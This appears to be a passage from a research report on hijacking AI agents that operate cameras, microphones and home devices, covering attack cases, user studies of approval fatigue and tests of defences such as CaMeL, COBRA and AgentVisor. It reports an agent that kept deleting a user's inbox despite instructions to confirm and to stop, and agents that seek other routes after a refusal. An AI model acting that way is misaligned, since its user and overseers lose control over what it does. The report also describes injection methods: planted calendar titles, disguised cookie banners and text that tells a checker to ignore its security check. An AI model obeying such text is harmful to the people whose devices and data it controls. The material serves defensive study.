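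This is the same loop that runs an ordinary phone agent, but here the attacker is the agent's user, so he doesn't have to mislead it about what its user wants. Making AI assistants more resistant to planted text would not protect the victim, who may never have used one. The attacker spies through PromptSpy's main function, conventional remote control, rather than through the model. Remote control lets him watch the screen, tap and type, and capture the PIN that unlocks the phone.

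PromptSpy may not have had any victims. ESET hadn't detected it on any of its customers' devices and thinks it may be a proof of concept. However, somebody had set up a website to distribute it and another that imitated a bank, apparently aimed at people in Argentina, so ESET doesn't rule out real attacks.

### Why a hijacking might go unreported

Neither Google nor Proofpoint describes a confirmed case of an attacker using someone else's agent to operate a camera, microphone or home device. BragJack's discoverer had also seen no real attacks of that kind when he published. But Google examined web pages and Proofpoint examined criminal forums, and victims of such attacks might not appear in either.

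Suppose the stranger's email to Ana had worked and she had been out of the room during the call. She might not have known about the call herself. Her mail service would show that the message arrived, and her video program would show that her account joined a meeting. The operating system might have noted that the video program used the camera. Each entry would be true, but none would connect the email with the call, so anyone reading them would conclude that Ana had joined a meeting. Similarly, SiliconANGLE (2026) says that because OpenClaw acts with legitimate authority, malicious activity can look normal, which delays detection.

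An investigator would need a record of what the model read, which tool it called and with what details to connect the email with the call. Triggs had this record in the agent's logs, where he followed the attack from the email through the search of his documents to the reply. Many users can't do this because, as Dong and colleagues point out, many interfaces show only the final answer or a brief summary of the agent's actions. The application still has access to the details of a tool call and could store them.

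Even a good log can mislead someone who reads only part of it, for example only the exchange in which a Gemini user's "thanks" set off the boiler. In the criminal invitation that Proofpoint found, the attacker tells the agent to delete the instructions afterwards, which could remove the original from the calendar. A forged command is harder to trace because the log shows it as the user's own request unless the software also records which program sent it.

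On a Mac, OpenClaw has to start the camera briefly to check which way it is pointing. This turns on the camera light, although the program keeps no picture. An owner who notices the light can't tell from it whether anyone has recorded her, and she may not suspect the agent at all.

The lack of reports is therefore better evidence about effects that people would notice than about those they could easily miss. People who come home to raised shutters or a hot boiler have a reason to ask what happened, even if many would blame a faulty device. If such incidents were common, somebody would probably have traced one to an assistant by now. A photo taken while the owner has the app open gives her much less reason to investigate. Companies that run an assistant on their own servers can look for such cases more easily than its users can, because both the planted text and the resulting tool call pass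 through their systems.

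## Studies of whether people notice and stop such actions

Many products rely on the user to catch a hijacked action as it happens, for example by refusing an unexpected confirmation request, or by seeing the camera light and ending the call. This works only if the user notices the signal, understands it and reacts in time. Researchers were testing people on similar signals long before agents existed.

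### Android's permission screens

In 2011, Android showed users an app's permissions when they installed it, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers asked the observed group to install a coupon app on their own phones, then asked what had been on the page they had just passed. Of the 24 people counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but hadn't looked, and ten didn't know it existed.

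Few people understood what the permissions meant. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three of their multiple-choice questions correctly, although the marking was strict and about half of all answers were at least partly right. Of those asked about the camera permission, 37% knew that it let an app take pictures at any time.

Three of the ten people who ignored the list said they used to read it. Felt and colleagues suspect warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps triggered such a warning. But one in five participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. The researchers hoped that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. That can work for an app with thousands of users, but nobody else sees the confirmation on Ana's screen.

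### The webcam light

In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice when a laptop's camera turns on. They told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk, then took a short test on paper in front of the same laptop. During each task, the camera recorded for ten seconds and a blue light beside the lens came on.

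When the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the camera for the computer task, and none did for the paper test. More remembered the light when they saw it in a list of possible events. The recordings roughly confirm those higher figures, since 49% of participants looked at the camera during the computer task, all within four seconds.

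In a second experiment with 81 people, some also saw a large red camera symbol that blinked on the screen and then shrank into a corner. The table gives the shares who chose each event from the list:

| Signal | Noticed it, computer task | Said the camera recorded, computer task | Noticed it, paper test | Said the camera recorded, paper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, first experiment | 45% | 34% | 5% | 5% |
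| Light, second experiment | 41% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| Light and red symbol | 93% | 25% | 59% | 18% |

The symbol made people much more likely to notice something, but not clearly more likely to understand it. Some remembered only red arrows or shapes. In the second experiment, the two groups' understanding differed so little that the difference could be chance, and some people may not have realised they could choose more than one answer.

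A camera's indicator light can't warn anyone if an attacker can turn it off. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that on some MacBooks and iMacs made until about 2008, an ordinary program could reprogram the camera's chip and film with the light off. Apple had tried to prevent this with a "hardware interlock" between the sensor and the light, according to AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users*. By 2015, most webcam lights shared a connection with the camera and came on with it, though software still controlled some. In Graham Cluley's *Webcam spying without turning on the LED?*, the security researcher Charlie Miller said a similar attack might work on newer Macs, depending on how well Apple had secured the hardware.

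An attacker who steers an agent may not need to disable the webcam's indicator light, because the user may assume it is on for an innocent reason. Portnoff and colleagues surveyed 492 webcam owners, of whom 19 had seen the light come on when they weren't using the camera. All but one of the 19 thought this was normal or the result of human error. The other owner had ransomware that turned on the camera to frighten its victims.

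A lens cover blocks the camera's view even if the user never notices the indicator light, but it does not block the microphone. According to *Smart Webcam Cover*, 59% of Americans cover their webcams, but 61.5% of 200 people surveyed sometimes forgot to put the cover back after using the camera.

### People supervising an agent

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each completed three tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a malicious email led a mail agent to send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

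Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything when the sole warning was a notice at the start. The share was 20% with a small warning beside each of the agent's answers, and 25% with a dialog that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack, though about three-quarters had said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI. Technical professionals did no better than other participants.

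These figures partly reflect how well the attacks were hidden. One travel agent inflated a competitor's price, which people could detect only by checking the price elsewhere. The comparison between warnings is uncertain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but gives results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The interrupting dialog would also need software that had already detected a possible problem.

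Li and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task shift from asking whether it is safe to asking whether it is done. The results of *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. In that study, 36 people were given programming tasks and an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily spotted faults that caused visible failures, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. The stranger's email to Ana would produce this less visible kind of fault, because she would still receive the summary she asked for.

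Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described paying less attention after the AI had repeatedly succeeded. One stopped checking the agent's work once it seemed to be doing a good job, and another scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked. A third became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If visible mistakes restore people's attention, an attacker benefits from an agent that does its ordinary work well.

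In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond them. One group had to approve or deny every action. It allowed 40% of the unnecessary ones, ranging from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport.

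Another group first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the agent asked them about an unnecessary action, they approved it 67% of the time. They let more unnecessary actions through than the group that decided on everything, though they rated their control about as highly. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the other group's 40%, because this group saw an action only if their own rules required the agent to ask.

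Approving an unnecessary action isn't always a mistake, since a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance nobody asked the agent to buy. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake, and no attacker was involved. But Yan's results show that people often approve a useful-looking action they didn't request, and an attacker can try to make his action look useful.

Someone who notices an unwanted action may still be unable to stop it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Refusing an agent's request may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal.

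### What a high approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. These rates may mean that the requests are good or that users aren't reading them. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% and a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100%, a difference of only three percentage points.

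Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. They reject commands less often, but that doesn't prove inattention. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, whereas a command is usually a small step in work she has already accepted.

A better test includes a request that the user should clearly refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

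This is the most direct evidence that people get used to approving requests, but it has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, and testers who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The company also published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the quality of the requests can't easily explain such a low refusal rate, because the dangerous command was plainly bad.

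Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

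*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval didn't make the effect clear (some reports fall into both groups). The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

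Better explanations might help some of these users. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people to guess what they are approving, and that most products show only a raw command on a single line. But Yan's participants saw each action described in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved many actions that the task didn't require. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, because the warnings made it seem transparent. To help Ana, a request to join a meeting would also have to show that the link came from a stranger's email.

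### Cameras, microphones and homes

None of these studies tested whether people notice when a hijacked agent uses a camera, a microphone or a device in the home. The nine scenarios in Li and colleagues' study involved things like job applications, medical reports, code and email. Yan's classification of agent actions includes control of the physical world, but the simulated day didn't test it. Anthropic's testers reviewed only coding commands. Portnoff and colleagues tested a camera, but the participants had no agent that might have turned it on.

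People using an agent may do worse than Portnoff's participants. A user who has just given an agent a task expects it to open windows and click buttons. If the camera light comes on, she may assume the agent needs the camera. If the attack is set to run when she says "thanks", she may think the assistant misheard her.

The light may also be on for less time than in Portnoff's experiment. The camera there recorded for ten seconds, but an agent can take a photo in a moment. The researchers warned that an attacker could wait until nobody was using the computer, and could learn the victim's routine through the microphone, which had no indicator light. An agent with access to the calendar might make this easier by revealing when its user will be out.

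People at home should notice lights going out or shutters rising more easily than they would notice a small blue light. The closest real-world test is Esposito and colleagues' attack on the Amazon Echo in three homes. The attack mostly went unnoticed, but the sample is too small to estimate how often people notice.

If the user is away, she can still get a confirmation request on her phone, but she can't see what is happening at home. A request to turn on the boiler may seem reasonable when she is about to leave work, even if a stranger's message prompted it. Other people in the home may not receive the request, even if the camera would record them.

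## Tests of defences

If users often approve or overlook hijacked actions, the defences that stop them can't depend on users' attention. Such defences can be built into the model's training, the program around the model, the browser or operating system, or the device that carries out the action. A fair test reports both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because an agent that refused everything would be safe but useless.

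Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel, chat and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker tries to add another task. None of its four settings is a home with devices to operate.

### Training the model and filtering what it reads

The simplest defence is to make the model ignore instructions in outside text. A developer can mark that text, repeat the user's request after it, or train the model on examples of attacks. A filter, usually a classifier, can also screen the text for planted instructions.

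Defences that stop almost every attack on a fixed list of known ones can fail against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, some designed against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model produce harmful content. The original tests of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them. Marking the text and repeating the user's request had each held the success rate of AgentDojo's built-in attacks to as low as 1%, but an automated search that kept rewording the planted text got past each more than 95% of the time. One successful wording presented the attacker's task as a step the user's task required, so repeating the user's task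 did not help.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Attackers can also gain by learning from each attempt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an automated attacker revised after seeing each outcome. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged across the defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for revised ones. Defences that had done best against the fixed attacks, including a trained model and a filter, let through up to 50% of the revised ones. On another small model, the gap between fixed and revised attacks was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

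Unfamiliar tasks can weaken a model trained to resist injection too. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, one such model, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% of the time on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with less predictable tasks. The model also completed only 53.4% of the tasks on AgentDyn, well below its result on AgentDojo.

Filters tend to reduce an agent's usefulness more than other defences do. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested a ProtectAI classifier on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The classifier cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 6.8%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack by about a third, from 63.5% to 40.6%.

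*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't carry over directly to devices, because a program can search an answer for a known secret but can't tell from a click on "Join" whether the user wanted it.

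Most of these tests used older or smaller models than the best ones now on sale, and Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 suggest that training has improved a good deal. But Willison (2025) raises an objection in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that doesn't depend on the exact rate. He argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. That standard is fair where a single successful attack unlocks the front door, but harsh on a defence that makes an attacker send 100 emails instead of two, since somebody may notice the extra emails.

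### CaMeL and the calendar

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and it is built so that a fooled model can do little. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work without seeing outside text, a quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan.

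Suppose Ana asks for a summary of this week's calendar, and a stranger has sent her an invitation whose title contains an order to start the boiler.

1. The privileged model receives Ana's request and a description of the available tools, but nothing from the calendar. It writes a short program, in effect:

```
events  = read_calendar("this week")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these events", events)
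show_user(summary)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the events. It tags them with their source and with who may read them.

3. The quarantined model reads the titles, including the order about the boiler. Even if it falls for the order completely, it can only return text. The interpreter stores that text as the summary and tags it as derived from the calendar.

4. The interpreter shows Ana the summary and stops, because the program has no more lines.

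The boiler stays off because the privileged model wrote the three lines before the stranger's title arrived, and none of them calls the boiler. In the attack by Nassi and colleagues, the model had already received the title when it planned the next step. Rewording the title, however persuasively, makes no difference to CaMeL.

The stranger can still corrupt the summary, for example by having it report a cancelled meeting or recommend a fraudulent website. The defence blocks the delayed attack, in which Ana's "thanks" set off the boiler, only if the privileged model plans its response without seeing the earlier summary. If a developer passes the whole conversation back to that model for convenience, the stranger's words reach it on the next turn.

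Some requests need outside text to determine an action. If Ana asks the agent to join her three o'clock meeting, it has to open a link from her calendar, and a stranger may have written that link. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help, because opening the link is part of the plan. CaMeL uses the tags for such cases. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its details and their tags to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for meetings could allow links from colleagues' invitations and ask Ana about any other. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this kind of tracking formally and argues that changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value that tests as trusted.

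*SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys*, which both present rival defences, report a 0% attack success rate against CaMeL, in *SecureClaw*'s case across all 629 of AgentDojo's attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that a near-zero rate on fixed attacks can mean little, but CaMeL's structure gives a reason to expect its rate to last.

This makes CaMeL less useful, though estimates of how much less vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo under a strict policy that rejects any tool call containing untrusted data. Two papers promoting competing systems report much lower rates. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. *AgentSys* reports almost the same rate for CaMeL, 30%, compared with 63.5% for the unprotected agent.

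Part of the difference may come from how testers describe the tools. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's planner must write code to process the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions omit the output format, which CaMeL needs to achieve reasonable results. A developer can add it with modest effort, once for each set of tools.

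Somebody must also write and update the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. The alternative is to ask the user about every doubtful call, which again leads users to approve calls out of fatigue, as Anthropic observed among its paid testers.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. In a home, it could therefore let a program turn on an oven and then block the program's next step, leaving the oven on. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension examines the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain action or requiring the program to close whatever it opens. The analysis treats loops conservatively, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

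### Plans for an agent that has to look at the screen

CaMeL's planner can predict what a calendar tool will do, but an agent that operates a computer by clicking usually looks at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as closing a cookie banner if one covers the page or opening the browser if it is not open. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which condition holds. The plans had about 40 branches each, compared with about four for AgentDojo's tasks.

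The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence. That figure allows five attempts at each task, with which the protected version completed 62. It completed only 31 on the first attempt. A user normally gets one attempt, and a failed attempt may already have moved files or sent a message.

Foerster and colleagues also attacked their own design without adding any instruction, by making an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The approved plan included closing cookie banners, so the quarantined model pointed to the advertisement's button, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The attacker had only supplied a false reason to take a branch that was already in the plan, which the researchers call branch steering. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and using a second model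 as a check, but found attacks that got past both.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defence called COBRA, developed by a team that includes several of the same researchers. In COBRA, the planner attaches limits to each branch in advance, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may send. Software outside the models then checks every web request and tool call against those limits. On the team's own benchmark, branch steering worked 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against one with only a fixed plan, and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of the fixed-plan system's usefulness on that benchmark.

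Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 desktop tasks without protection and 38.8% inside COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task.

COBRA can set finer limits when it has more information about a website. With only a list of permitted sites, it blocked the five attacks that contacted a different site but none of the 14 that misused the permitted one. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on a software project, and planted text contained instructions to add an access key to a project on the same site. With an approved description of each site's operations, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks. A smart-home website would need a similar description, because reading the temperature and unlocking the door may both use the same address.

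COBRA doesn't inspect actions that stay inside the computer or use other channels. Zingrillo and colleagues cite a desktop program writing a file and an email program sending a message. COBRA also wouldn't check a local program that switches on the camera, although a fixed plan could still keep the agent from starting that program.

### AgentVisor

CaMeL's restrictions arise because it plans before reading. An alternative is to let the agent read and plan as usual, then have a separate component inspect each tool call. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the checker and keeps outside text away from it. The checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned-up list of earlier calls with short summaries of their results.

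AgentVisor's checker tests whether the assistant should be using the tool at all, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match her request. Unlike PROTEA, which looked for harmful steps in robot plans without access to the request, AgentVisor can reject a harmless-looking call to the boiler because Ana only wanted a summary. If a call fails the check, the agent is given the reason and one chance to correct it.

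Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of usefulness of 1.45%. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks with or without the checker. The checker increased the time per task from about 6.5 seconds to 9.1, and to 11.3 during an attack. This delay is tolerable when an agent manages a calendar but awkward when it controls a robot arm that has to react quickly.

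The low success rate is largely due to weak attacks. Six of the seven styles of planted text worked less than 4% of the time on GPT-4o with no defence. The seventh is a better test, and AgentVisor cut its success rate from 45.1% to 0.7%. The attacks written to mislead AgentVisor's checker also failed, but they used wordings such as an order to ignore the security check. An attacker who keeps adjusting the text until it works, as in Nasr and colleagues' work, might do better.

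AgentVisor's checker never reads a stranger's email, but some of the email's words can reach it through an argument the agent copied or a summary of a result. The stranger could use those words to try to influence the checker. AgentVisor offers no guarantee like CaMeL's, because its checker is a model making a judgement. The agent's corrected call also runs immediately, without a second inspection. Allowing more rounds of correction didn't reduce the measured success rate, but one bad call is enough to unlock a door. Ying and colleagues tested only text and leave attacks through images and sound to future work.

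### Chrome, Windows and Android

Google has put a similar checker into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the "User Alignment Critic", a model that approves or vetoes each action Gemini proposes. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Google Cloud lists it among the protections for auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini operate websites.

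Chrome also limits which sites the agent can access during a task. Parker describes two lists, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A component with no access to web content selects the relevant sites. If an advertisement on a permitted page comes from an unlisted site, Chrome doesn't pass it to the model. This design is more practical than Trail of Bits' proposal to block all requests once an agent has read two sites, because it lets a shopper's agent work with several shops. At launch, though, Google had built only a simpler version that tracked the second list.

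Such limits do not remove the weakness that COBRA's tests exposed, since a malicious comment on a permitted site can still lead to misuse of that site. The code that enforces the list of permitted sites can also have flaws. Mudryi and colleagues found a way around the domain check in Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent.

Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a stored password. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so text on a page can't stop Chrome from asking. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. A classifier also checks every page for planted instructions. Google tests these defences with automated attacks and offers outsiders up to $20,000 for breaking through them. Parker gives no success rates, so readers can't compare them with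 AgentVisor or CaMeL.

In a Windows preview that Microsoft began in late 2025, an agent runs under its own account and in a separate desktop session called an agent workspace. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on. Separate accounts let the system distinguish the agent from the user in permissions and logs, but they don't protect whatever the user shares with the agent. If the user lets the agent run their calling program with access to the camera, a stranger who steers the agent can still join a call.

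Google Play's rules forbid ordinary apps from using Android's accessibility services to plan and carry out actions on their own, but they don't technically prevent apps from doing so. The rules also don't cover apps installed from elsewhere, or agents that run on a computer and control the phone through its debugging connection, like the ones that Zhang, Xie and colleagues attacked.

All three platforms can ask for confirmation, and Google extended this to device actions after the calendar study. People refuse few bad requests once they have seen dozens of harmless ones, so it matters which actions need confirmation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes tiers in which, for example, a change to the user's own files needs a light confirmation only if some detail of it came from an untrusted source. In a home, an agent following this approach could read the thermostat without asking, but it would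 ask about a meeting link from a stranger and always ask before unlocking a door, spending money or switching on a microphone.

As Zenity's attacks on Atlas showed, the platform must put the question itself, and the rule must cover every path to the same effect.

### Limits in the device

If all these defences fail and the attacker chooses every tool call the agent makes, he can send the devices any command the agent could send. The effect depends on how the devices respond, and some parts of a device don't respond to commands at all.

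A plastic shutter over a camera blocks the lens even if an attacker controls the agent, the calling program or the whole laptop, because software can't open it. It doesn't help while the user has it open for a call, and it doesn't block the microphone. Apple's newer laptops disconnect the microphone in hardware when the lid is closed, which prevents eavesdropping through it while the laptop is not in use.

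An indicator light is reliable if the same current powers both the sensor and the light. *iSeeYou* showed that older MacBooks lacked this protection in practice. Even a correctly wired light can't stop a recording, and most participants in a study by Portnoff and colleagues didn't notice the light.

Boilers, ovens and robots can have built-in physical limits. A thermal cut-out stops the heating when the water gets too hot, whatever the thermostat app is set to, and a motor too weak to crush a hand is still too weak after a hijacking. These limits prevent extreme harm but not everyday harm. The cut-out won't stop a boiler from heating an empty flat to a normal temperature for a week, and a weak robot arm can still knock a glass off the table or put medicine in the bin.

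Such a limit works only if the agent can't change it. The rotation limit in Sun and Zhang's robot example was a number in a settings file. The attacker tightened it, but the same access might let them loosen it. A safety limit therefore belongs in the hardware, or in a controller the agent can't access.

Requiring a button press at the device protects against remote attackers, because somebody has to be standing there. It suits tasks such as pairing a new phone with a speaker or unlocking a robot's cutting tool. It does not protect against an attacker who lives in the house, and an attacker who controls the display can trick someone into pressing the button by showing a message that the device needs restarting. The main drawback is that owners lose remote control, which is often why they bought the device.

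None of the studies of agents measured how much harm these parts prevent. The case for them is based on how they work, and each provides only a narrow guarantee. For example, a shutter blocks the camera's view only while the shutter is closed.

### Which defence stops which attack

Most defences target planted text. The picture changes when the attacker forges a command or plays a sound near the microphone.

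| Defence | Planted text | Forged command | Sound or image at the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Fewer attacks succeed, but persistent attackers get through | No help, because the order appears to be the user's | Text filters don't cover it |
| CaMeL | Blocks calls that aren't in the plan; false answers remain | No help | Helps with text in a picture that only the quarantined model reads, but not with speech taken for the user's |
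| COBRA | Also limits where each branch may lead, for web requests and tool calls | No help if the forged order sets the plan | Limits what false screen content can do; no help with speech taken for the user's |
| AgentVisor | Blocked nearly all attacks tested | No help, because the call matches the forged request | Untested |
| Chrome's critic and site lists | Should block many unrelated actions; no published rates | No help if code calls the panel's functions directly | No published test |
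| Separate account for the agent | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach | The same, if the order goes through the agent | The same |
| Confirmation from the platform | Works if the user reads it and refuses | The same, unless the attacker can change the rules | The same |
| Checking which program sent an order | No help | Blocks programs that only pose as the user's interface | No help |
| Shutter, hardware limit or button at the device | Caps the harm | Caps the harm | Caps the harm |

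CaMeL shows why the results in the forged-command column are so different. As Nikolaou and colleagues note, it treats the user's prompt as trusted. If a malicious extension submits a prompt in Ana's name asking to turn on the boiler, the privileged model writes a program to do it. The command didn't come from an email or a calendar, so it carries no suspicious tag and the policy allows it. CaMeL therefore carries out the attacker's command even though every part of it works as designed. AgentVisor and Chrome's critic would fail in the same way as the guard that Lee and colleagues built, which also treated the request as trusted.

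Checking where a command came from is a much simpler defence, and it works against many forged commands. Claude for Chrome could have rejected scripted clicks with a line of code, and the browser agents that Lee and colleagues attacked could have checked the origin of each message. Such checks barely reduce an agent's usefulness, because the real user's commands already come from the expected source. They fail if an attacker takes over that source, as extensions did with Chrome's Gemini panel.

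Speech is harder to sort by source. If a hidden loudspeaker adds a phrase while Ana is talking to her assistant, the microphone picks up both voices as one request, and CaMeL's planner treats the added phrase as hers. Comparing the signals from several microphones may expose a laser or an ultrasonic command, but a recording played at normal volume resembles a person speaking in the room. For a door lock, the remaining protection is to require confirmation on Ana's own phone or a code typed at the door.
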